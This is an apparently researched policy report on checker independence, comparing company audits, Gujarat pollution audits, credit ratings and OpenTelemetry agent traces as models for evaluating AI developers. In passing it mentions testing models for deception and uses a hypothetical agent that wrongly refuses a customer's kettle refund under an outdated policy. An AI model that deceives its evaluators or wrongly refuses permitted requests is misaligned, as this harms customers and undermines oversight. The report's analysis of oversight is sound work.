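A manufacturer with factories in 40 countries wants an auditor that can send trained people to all of them. The Big Four run worldwide networks of national firms under a shared name. Smaller firms have networks too, but often with fewer specialists in each country. Reputation also matters, because a board that picks a little-known auditor has to justify the choice to investors and will look careless if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

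A firm also has to spend heavily before it can win its first large client. To audit a big bank, it might need 50 specialists at £150,000 each, or £7.5 million a year. A Big Four firm can spread that cost over several banks, but a newcomer has no bank clients to help pay for it. Mistakes can also lead to fines. The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026) reported that Grant Thornton, a mid-sized firm, had retreated from large UK audits after being fined for shortcomings and was trying to return.

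The risk of lawsuits also deters smaller firms from bidding for large audits. If investors won $1 billion from an audit firm with 5,000 partners, it would cost $200,000 per partner before insurance. At a firm with 250 partners, it would cost $4 million each and probably bankrupt the firm. Economists and business groups have proposed capping auditors' liability to encourage smaller firms to bid. PLANSPONSOR's *No Action Needed for Public Co. Audit Market Dominance* reports that when GAO asked companies and auditors about this and similar ideas in 2007, none had wide support.

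Companies used to keep the same auditor for decades, so new auditors had few chances to show what they could do. In a 2003 GAO chart of auditor tenure at Fortune 1000 companies, 40 companies had been with their auditor for less than two years, and 37 of those were former Andersen clients that had to switch.

A company that wants one of the four largest firms as its auditor may have only one to choose from. Suppose PwC audits a company and has to step down, while Deloitte is designing the company's financial software and EY is valuing its property. An auditor isn't allowed to check its own work, so only KPMG can bid unless the company ends one of the other contracts in time. The Financial Reporting Council advises companies to plan for this before they put an audit out to tender.

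### What the move cost Andersen's clients

Andersen's collapse forced more than a thousand companies to switch auditors within months. GAO followed 1,085 of them and found that 87% went to another of the largest firms. Only one company with assets above $5 billion chose a smaller firm. The collapse therefore did almost nothing to bring new firms into the top of the market.

A new auditor has to learn how the company works, where its risks lie and which of its controls can be trusted. In *The Association between Audit-Firm Tenure and Audit Fees Paid to Successor Auditors* (2007), Kealey, Lee and Stein found that companies that had been with Andersen longer paid their next auditor more. One possible explanation is that an auditor builds up knowledge over a long relationship and the next firm has to acquire it again, although long-standing clients may also have been harder to audit for other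 reasons.

Whole Andersen teams moved to the surviving firms, and some clients reduced the cost of switching by hiring the firm their old team had joined. Blouin, Grein and Rountree found in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (2007) that companies with higher switching costs were more likely to do this. These companies kept auditors who already knew them, but those auditors had worked under Andersen's management. An AI deployer that changes monitoring vendors usually can't keep the old vendor's engineers, but it depends much less on their knowledge.

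The cost of later switches is harder to estimate, because companies that switch voluntarily tend to have a reason. GAO asked the audit firms about costs for its second *Public Accounting Firms* report (2003), on compulsory rotation. Nearly all the large firms expected the first year of a new audit to cost them at least 20% more than later years. They opposed compulsory rotation, so they had a motive to give high estimates.

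Gerakos and Syverson (2015), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, used US companies' choices among the Big Four at different fees to estimate how much each company valued its preferred firm over the next best. They calculated that if one of the four disappeared, clients would lose $1.2–1.8 billion in value simply because some could no longer hire the auditor they preferred. Fees might also rise by about $0.5 billion a year. The estimate covers only losses to companies, not any effect on investors who rely on the audits.

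### Fees and quality

GAO looked for signs that the Big Four were overcharging and found none. In 2003 it found no evidence that concentration had weakened price competition so far, but warned that this could happen. GAO reports that in 2007 it surveyed a stratified random sample of 595 public companies and got 406 usable replies. Treasury & Risk's *GAO says four accounting firms is enough* (2008) reported that 82% of large companies thought they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, and about 60% considered competition insufficient. But Hickman noted in *The Accountant* that GAO again found no adverse effect on fees. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) concluded that concentration did "not call for immediate action".

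These results are compatible, because a company can dislike having only three options and still get a fair price if all three want the work. Fees rose sharply after 2002, but so did the amount of work, because Congress had passed new rules on auditing companies' internal controls. The cost of that extra work is hard to separate from any increase in the firms' pricing power.

Audit quality is harder to measure than price. Researchers mostly use indirect signs, such as whether a company later has to correct its accounts or whether its profits repeatedly only just reach analysts' forecasts, and studies using these signs have produced conflicting results.

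*Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2012) compared US cities and found that companies were more likely to use accounting estimates to reach analysts' forecasts where the local audit market was more concentrated. This suggests that auditors with less competition were more lenient.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) also compared US cities in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, but found that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts where auditors faced more competition. One explanation is that an auditor who objects to a doubtful figure can more easily lose the client if there are several rivals nearby, a risk AI evaluators also face.

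*Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) may help to explain the disagreement. Across 42 countries, it found better-quality accounts where the Big Four together had a larger market share, but worse-quality accounts where one or two of the four dominated the others. Large firms might do better audits because they have more expertise and more reputation to lose, but only while they have competitors of similar size. Countries with many Big Four clients also tend to differ in other ways, such as having stricter courts, so the comparison can't prove that the firms caused the difference.

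US inspections also suggest a benefit of size. Ho and Flook report how often inspectors found that an auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors choose most audits for their risk, so these rates are probably higher than a random sample would give. In 2025 they inspected only 27 Grant Thornton audits and 29 BDO audits, compared with 64 at each of the Big Four, but the difference in rates is too large to be mainly chance. A rule that simply moved clients from the Big Four to smaller firms could give investors worse audits, at least for a few years.

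The CMA was more concerned about incentives than fees. It found in 2019 that companies chose their own auditors, sometimes for "cultural fit" rather than tough scrutiny. It also found that the Big Four did 97% of the largest companies' audits and earned at least three quarters of their revenue from other services. More competitors would address only the Big Four's share of audits, and would give a company that wants an easy audit more firms to ask.

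### Too few to punish

After Andersen, prosecutors knew that a criminal charge could destroy an audit firm before any trial. In 2005, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in the United States. The Justice Department agreed to postpone the charges and eventually drop them if KPMG paid $456 million and reformed. The attorney general said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A conviction might also have left large companies with only three auditors to choose from, and some companies with no auditor free of conflicts of interest.

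Regulators can still punish the Big Four. They can fine a firm, ban individual partners or stop it from taking new clients for a time. In 2023, the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction and services company that collapsed in 2018. But the fine was under 1% of KPMG's annual UK revenue. Closing the firm would have been a far harsher penalty, but a threat to do so would have been much less believable.

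Fines can also make the market more concentrated. KPMG could afford its penalty and continue, but Grant Thornton withdrew from large audits after being fined. If regulators were more lenient with smaller firms to keep them in the market, investors would be relying on auditors that already had higher deficiency rates. In its *Market Study on Statutory Audit Services* (2019), the UK government consulted on measures to limit the damage if a Big Four firm failed, because a regulator with a plan for a firm's collapse can threaten that firm more credibly.

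### Selling advice to the companies they audit

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. If Andersen had refused to approve Enron's accounts, it could have lost both. A firm that has advised on a company's financial systems may also end up checking its own work.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from providing many services to audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The EU bans a similar list of services and, over time, limits fees for permitted non-audit services to 70% of the average audit fee for the previous three years. If Enron had paid $25 million a year for its audits, this cap would have limited Andersen's fees for other work to $17.5 million a year.

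The European Commission's figures suggest that companies rarely reach the cap. Of the audit committees that replied to its survey, 1% said their company had exceeded the cap, but only about a third reviewed the calculation, so some breaches may have gone unnoticed. Committees involved in approving non-audit services refused them in 2% of cases, and none gave the cap as a reason.

Auditors of EU public interest entities got 67% of their turnover from non-audit work in 2021, with 11% coming from companies they also audited and 56% from other clients. The limits on non-audit work apply to the 11%. Work for other clients creates a less direct problem. Partners who earn more from consulting may give audit less attention and investment, and an audit firm may hope to become a client's consultant once its term as auditor ends.

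### A regulator that reads the files

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors of US-listed companies and can fine or bar them. Before that, US audit firms mostly reviewed each other. PCAOB inspectors read an auditor's working papers, ask what evidence supported each important judgement, and publish the number of deficient audits.

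The falling deficiency rates in the table are encouraging, and EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But rates can also fall if inspectors choose easier audits or become less strict. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) provides better evidence of what inspections do by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often, than auditors in countries such as China that for years didn't let the PCAOB inspect them. The inspections seem to have made auditors more willing to report bad news, even though their clients still paid them.

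### Making companies change auditor

The EU generally requires public interest entities to change audit firm after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 with a joint audit. Britain requires a tender after ten years and a new firm after 20. These rules are meant to give auditors less reason to overlook problems, since they know a successor will soon read their files, and to give smaller firms a chance to win the work at each change.

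Few smaller firms have benefited from auditor rotation at the top of the UK market. In 2024, all 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor moved from one Big Four firm to another. In the European Commission's survey, 12% of audit committees that had changed auditor rated the effect of rotation as positive and 22% as neutral, while 51% thought it was too early to tell or hadn't assessed it. Audit committees are poor judges of one possible benefit, greater auditor scepticism, because it can be unwelcome to the board.

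Italy has had compulsory rotation since 1975, which makes it a better test. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors charged about 16% less than normal in their first year, although they worked about 17% more hours, and then charged more than normal in later years. The two-period model of switching costs predicts this pattern. The quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. In the United States, where companies don't have to rotate firms, Gerakos and Syverson estimated that a ten-year limit would cost companies $2.7 billion in lost choice.

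Auditor rotation therefore has a definite drawback and an uncertain benefit. It seems most useful when a company has kept the same auditor for several decades, because by then complacency is a greater danger than a new auditor's inexperience.

### Two auditors for one company

In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign one opinion. A smaller firm can gain experience with a large client without doing the whole audit, and the company doesn't lose all its auditors' knowledge when one firm leaves. France has long required joint audits for companies that publish group accounts, and in 2021 it had 87% of all joint audits of public interest entities in the EU and Norway. It was also one of 13 countries where the Big Four weren't the four largest auditors by number of public interest entity audits. This is consistent with the argument that joint audits help smaller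 firms compete, but Bulgaria and Lithuania were also among the 13, and neither relies on joint audits as France does.

Denmark abolished its joint audit requirement in 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) found in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* that joint audits there had been associated with higher fees but not with measurably better accounts. Joint audit looks more promising as a way to keep smaller firms in the market than as a way to catch more errors. A fifth and sixth firm already familiar with large clients could be worth the extra fees if one of the Big Four collapsed.

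*CMA’s final report for statutory audit market study* (Tyrie, 2019) made four recommendations to the UK government. They included requiring joint audits for most of the FTSE 350, usually with one firm from outside the Big Four, and separating the Big Four's audit and consulting work.

### Separating audit from consulting

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority wanted an operational split, in which audit and consulting stay in one firm but audit has its own management, accounts and pay. An audit partner would then earn nothing extra when a consultant sold a project. The Financial Reporting Council asked the Big Four to make such changes by 2024, and they did so without a new law. A full break-up would go further, but audit teams need tax and valuation experts, many of whom work on the consulting side. EY planned to separate its audit and consulting businesses worldwide but dropped the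 plan in April 2023 after its US leaders objected.

UK audits have improved since 2018. Dean Beale, who runs the Centre for Public Interest Audit, credits operational separation, almost a decade of investment and an overhaul of the regulator (Umesh, 2026, *FRC’s latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*). The changes happened together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. In July, the FRC (2026) reported that quality was still improving but that a gap remained between the largest and smallest firms.

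### Britain drops its audit bill

Britain spent almost eight years preparing a larger reform. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* (2026) reports four major reviews in 2018 and 2019, one of which concluded that the FRC was not fit for purpose. Successive governments promised to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator.

On 19 January 2026, the business minister Blair McDougall told the parliamentary committee chair Liam Byrne that the government would not go ahead with the planned audit reforms. McDougall (2026) gave three reasons: some of the measures would raise costs for business, audits had improved enough to make major reform less urgent, and Parliament was short of time. The government still intends to put the FRC on a "proper statutory footing" when time allows.

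The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the reasons specious and warned that the FRC's progress could slip as political attention moved elsewhere. ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill* quotes the accountancy body's chief executive, who was disappointed but thought audit was in a vastly better state than in 2018. McDougall's second reason has some force, since audit has improved. But it improved while firms expected tougher laws, and the FRC still has no specific competition powers. It can encourage smaller firms but can't make a FTSE 350 company give one of them part of its audit.

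### Applying audit law to AI evaluators

AI evaluation already has some of audit's problems, including the conflict of interest created by Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Limits on other business with the same client are the audit remedy easiest to apply here, because they don't depend on how AI systems are measured. Rotation would work badly because an evaluator that had spent two years learning a developer's training systems would have to leave, and only a handful of others could replace it.

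The bigger difference is in the law around the work.

| | Company audit | Evaluation of AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The law entitles auditors to a company's books and to answers from its staff | The developer decides and can refuse requests |
| What to check against | Common accounting and auditing standards | No agreed method for the most serious risks |
| Publication | The auditor's opinion appears with the accounts, and the company can't edit it | Developers often have redaction rights |
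| Who checks the checker | Regulators inspect audit files and can fine firms | No regulator inspects evaluators' files |
| Liability | Clients, and sometimes investors, can sue over a careless audit | Mainly loss of reputation |

British law requires a company's staff to answer its auditor's questions and makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a misleading answer. An AI developer's employees have no comparable duty to answer questions from METR.

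Company audit's common standards would take longer to copy than its legal access and protection for reports. An auditor who doubts the value of unsold stock can apply a rule that the accounts must not value it at more than it is likely to sell for. No similar rule sets how much deception in tests makes a model too dangerous to release. Until one exists, two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same records, even if a law gave them access and protected their reports.

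Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it also helps to keep small firms out of large audits. Accenture could easily absorb a $50 million judgment that could close a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. If lawmakers made AI evaluators fully liable for what they missed, the work might move to a few large consulting firms, which are also the most likely to sell other services to the developers.

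Of the provisions in audit law, inspection would most help readers of a report like METR's. Auditors publish an opinion and keep nearly all their evidence confidential, much as METR had to, but a regulator can examine that evidence and check whether it supports the opinion. The public knows from these inspections that 8% of the Big Four audits inspected in 2025 were deficient, but nobody can calculate such a figure for METR, Apollo Research or Accenture.

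## Who chooses and pays the checker: pollution audits and credit ratings

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and four firms dominate the market, so it is hard to tell whether client control or market concentration does more harm. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat help to separate the two. In 2009, 42 audit firms served the few hundred plants in one study, so a shortage of competitors can't have been the reason that many of the auditors' readings were false.

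### False readings in a crowded market

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds studies of development policies. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

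The plants chose and paid their auditors, although an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in its sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

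To check the auditors' readings, the researchers paid engineering colleges to repeat them without warning. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within this limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading looks believable and attracts little attention. The colleges found that 59% of plants were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings showed a legal level when the true level was too high.

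### A new way to hire auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, into a new scheme, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The scheme changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
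- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False passes fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no report, which could distort the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for this, the fall was 19 percentage points (about two thirds) instead of 23.

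Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report pollution within the legal limit at a plant in the new scheme than at a plant that had hired them directly. The same firms reported more honestly under the new scheme, so its effect didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the scheme also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

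Better audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below 1.5 times the limit.

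### Which change mattered?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees, repeat measurements or bonuses, because most plants got the whole package or none. Only the bonuses started later, and when they did, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. That suggests the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

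Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money. A rough calculation shows why the parts may work better together. Suppose a team audits 15 plants a year and makes a profit of 5,000 rupees on each, or 75,000 in total. If a false report has a 20% chance of discovery, and discovery costs the team a year's work, the expected loss is:

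0.2 × 75,000 = 15,000 rupees

A plant would have to offer more than that to buy a false report. Without repeat measurements, the expected loss is close to zero. It is also zero if the fee only covers the auditor's costs, because the auditor has no profit to lose. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in new clients, which could easily be worth more than 15,000 rupees.

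Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's permission, and the changes took effect in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price, so a plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor. But according to 3ie, the regulator still had no independent repeat measurements in 2019, and its officials examined the auditors' reports themselves. An auditor who invents a reading is therefore less likely to be caught than in the experiment, so the 80% figure can't be applied to the statewide scheme.

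### How borrowers shop for ratings

Borrowers pay the agencies that rate their credit, and those agencies have few competitors. The number of competitors has changed over time, so researchers can study its effect. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Each step, such as from A− to A, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and some pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only these.

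The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Agencies originally charged investors, but they began charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, report that in 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most transactions, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million bond. A better rating that cut the interest rate on that bond by 0.1 percentage points would save the issuer $500,000 a year.

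Ratings shopping means asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the most favourable. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently gets a bond's rating right half the time, rates it one notch too high a quarter of the time, and rates it one notch too low a quarter of the time. With one agency, the errors cancel out on average. With two, the published rating is too high if at least one agency errs upwards, which has a 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, chance of happening.

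| Agencies consulted | Chance that the published rating is too high | Average inflation in notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.76 |

The same thing happens when an AI developer publishes only its best Arena score. Payment makes the problem worse, because agencies earn more if issuers pick them. If one of two agencies starts adding a notch to every rating, it will win about 81% of the business, assuming the two split ties equally. The honest agency then has to accept a much smaller share or raise its ratings too.

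Shopping for ratings works only if the issuer can suppress the ones it dislikes. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all public, taxable US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so a company gains little by rejecting either agency. Shopping is easier with structured products, such as securities that pool thousands of mortgages. An agency can't rate those from public accounts, so an issuer can avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the data.

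### What happened when Fitch grew

S&P and Moody's long dominated corporate ratings in the United States. Fitch became a serious competitor in the late 1990s, partly by merging with and buying smaller agencies. In the typical industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn compare how S&P and Moody's behaved between 1995 and 2006 under different levels of competition.

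Ratings from the two older agencies rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one notch higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers adjusted for differences between companies. Ratings also became less informative. Investors demand more interest on riskier bonds, so ratings should track interest rates, but that link was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high.

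The biggest difference was in predicting defaults. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. These figures come from one version of the test and use only S&P's ratings.

Ratings shopping doesn't explain this well, since S&P and Moody's covered almost every bond that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn think competition gave the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations. Suppose a generous rating earns an agency $1 million in extra business but carries a 1% chance of a scandal that wipes out its future profits. If those profits are worth $200 million, the expected loss is $2 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If competition reduces them to $50 million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the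 generous rating becomes profitable.

### Was competition really the cause?

Fitch didn't choose industries at random, so some other feature of those industries might explain the results. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing, and they got similar results when they predicted Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relationship between Fitch's share and ratings once they controlled for unobservable industry effects. They concluded that competition hadn't inflated ratings.

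*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016. It found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The effect of a new competitor may therefore depend on how it competes and how the others respond. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

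The evidence on payment is more consistent. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. Both teams worked for the same agency, so market concentration can't explain the difference.

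Concentration didn't guarantee accurate ratings either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three largest agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Becker and Milbourn's results don't cover that market, but the failures show that a valuable reputation doesn't always keep a dominant agency careful.

### What changed after 2008

US regulators helped make the three agencies powerful. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, began using ratings in its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It recognised S&P, Moody's and Fitch for this purpose but never defined what other agencies had to do to qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Congress passed a law in 2006 to open the market, and by March 2024 there were ten recognised agencies.

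The reforms after the crisis added supervision but left issuers paying the agencies. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, so that an agency's fee would depend less on giving issuers the ratings they wanted. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year and publish a summary. The SEC must also report whether agencies have acted on its earlier recommendations (SEC, 2025).

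Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examinations that year found one large credit rating agency and five smaller ones hadn't followed their own rating methods, and four smaller ones hadn't separated their analysts from their business staff. The SEC didn't name the agencies, so investors couldn't tell which agencies' ratings to distrust.

Congress also considered having an independent body assign rating agencies to structured products, which would have been closer to the Gujarat experiment. It told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting report from December 2012. The SEC never introduced such a system.

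The credit rating market is still highly concentrated. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012), the three largest agencies issued 96% of all ratings in the SEC's 2012 count. The Congressional Research Service's 2024 summary of SEC data puts their share of revenue at 91%. Because one figure counts ratings and the other revenue, they don't show a decline. More recent SEC counts, quoted in a press release by the smaller agency Egan-Jones, give S&P 50% and Moody's 31.7% of 2.11 million ratings. Those two shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,500, almost twice the US threshold for high concentration.

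Counting every outstanding rating favours agencies that have been in the market for decades, and market shares in newer business are different. Bancroft (2026) reports that Fitch led in ratings of mortgage- and asset-backed securities in the second quarter of 2026. But smaller agencies still face obstacles. Open Banker points out that California's largest public pension fund accepts only the three biggest agencies in several of its investment programmes. Egan-Jones (2026) announced that the SEC had declined in August 2026 to register it to rate asset-backed and government securities.

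Smaller agencies have been most successful in private ratings, which they show only to the issuer and selected investors. US insurers use these ratings to calculate how much capital to hold. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that private ratings made up 42% of the filings reviewed by the national association of insurance regulators in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier. Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

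In 2023, the association's analysts assessed 109 securities that had switched to private ratings and found nearly all of the private ratings higher than their own, by an average of 2.74 notches, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The average gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. This fits the view that newer agencies win business by being generous. But the sample is small, the analysts may have been too strict, and smaller agencies may rate securities that are harder to judge. The rating agencies have argued publicly over the figures.

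### When another checker helps

If the party being checked can pick its checker and hide unwelcome results, each additional checker gives it another chance to find a lenient one. Another checker is much more useful if the public sees every result. In the shopping example, when the issuer gets ratings from five honest agencies and publishes only the highest, the published rating is inflated by 0.76 notches. If all five ratings are public, their average error is zero, and investors can see how much the agencies disagree.

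Competition also works better when the people paying want accuracy. Becker and Milbourn contrast their results with research on stock analysts, which found positive effects from competition. Big investors pay for analysts' work indirectly and lose money if it is wrong. But charging investors instead of issuers for ratings wouldn't solve every problem. An insurer may want a high rating as much as the issuer does, because it can then hold less capital.

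Fast feedback also helps. Investors can test many of an analyst's forecasts within months, but a bond may not mature for 20 years, so a rating agency can give generous ratings for a long time before anyone finds out. In Gujarat, a second measurement usually followed the auditor's within a couple of weeks, and in the second year auditors were paid less if their readings matched it poorly.

AI evaluation could copy parts of this. Someone other than the developer could assign evaluators and pay them a fixed fee, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of their tests on a saved copy of the same model. This would work well for a test with a clear pass mark, but it would be much harder for METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, because no instrument can measure the true figure. Paying evaluators from a common fund would also end Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture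 for evaluation, but Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic to protect.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn, as a large AI developer's probably does. Random assignment also requires several competent evaluators, which AI still lacks for the hardest work.

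## Shared record formats and legal rights to move data

An evaluator can be fully independent of a company and still struggle to read its records without a particular vendor's software. Engineers have tried to solve this with formats that many tools can read, and the EU has given cloud customers a legal right to take their data elsewhere. Both measures help the kitchen goods retailer more than the shopper with the cracked kettle.

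### How OpenTelemetry records a refusal

OpenTelemetry is a free, open standard for recording what software does. It includes lists of agreed field names, called semantic conventions, and a method for sending records between tools. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a working group formed in April 2024 to write conventions for generative AI. The group started with calls to language models and has since added agents, tools, document searches and quality scores.

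A trace in this format is made of spans. Each span records one operation, with a name, a start and end time, and a set of named fields. It also identifies its parent, the span that started it, so that software can rebuild the whole task as a tree. The kettle refusal might look like this, with invented names and times:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent           2.9 s
├── chat model-x                    0.9 s
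├── execute_tool look_up_order      0.3 s
├── retrieval returns-policy        0.2 s
└── chat model-x                    1.4 s
```

The last line is the model call that wrote the refusal. Its record, slightly simplified, could contain:

```
"name": "chat model-x",
"parent": "invoke_agent refund-agent",
"gen_ai.operation.name": "chat",
"gen_ai.provider.name": "openai",
"gen_ai.request.model": "model-x",
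"gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 1840,
"gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 96,
"gen_ai.response.finish_reasons": ["stop"],
"server.address": "api.example.com"
```

An engineer could use this to work out what the call cost and why it was slow. But it doesn't show that the agent refused a refund or relied on an old policy. "Stop" means only that the model finished its answer normally.

The conventions have separate fields for the customer's message, the agent's reply and the text the model received, including the policy. Those fields stay empty unless someone switches them on. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) considers this a sensible default, because prompts contain personal data and a monitoring vendor may have looser access controls than the company's own database. A company that needs the text can store it separately and link to it from the span.

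The default still makes mistakes hard to investigate. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built 312 artificial traces. In 216 of them, one step picked the wrong record and a later step acted on it. They tested whether five leading language models could detect this fault and find the step where it began. With full traces, the models found that step 33.8% to 97.2% of the time. With only the fields that fitted OpenTelemetry's conventions, they still detected almost every fault but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

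Zhu and Pu chose those fields conservatively, so a retailer that switched on the text fields would probably do better. Their traces also ended with a check that flagged the failure, but the kettle trace has none, so the refusal would look like a success.

A smaller comparison suggests that vendors' own formats have gaps too. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) tried to work out from traces what an agent had done, on whose authority, under which policy and for what reasons. The reconstructions were between 42.9% and 85.7% complete across six vendors' formats, and the formats as a whole had a gap in recording the agent's reasoning. The test used one worked example per vendor, so it is weak evidence of which vendor is best.

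### Few of the fields are stable

In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, only three general-purpose fields have the status "Stable": the server's address, its port and the type of any error. The AI-specific fields, whose names start with `gen_ai.`, have the status "Development", so their names and structure may still change. The AI conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Holloran reported on 4 December 2026 that everything in them still had "Development" status.

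Earlier changes show how this can split a company's records. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the AI supplier from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how traces store conversations. Existing recording software is supposed to keep using the older names until an engineer opts in to the new ones. If the retailer switched halfway through its two years of traces, a search for the new name would miss the first year.

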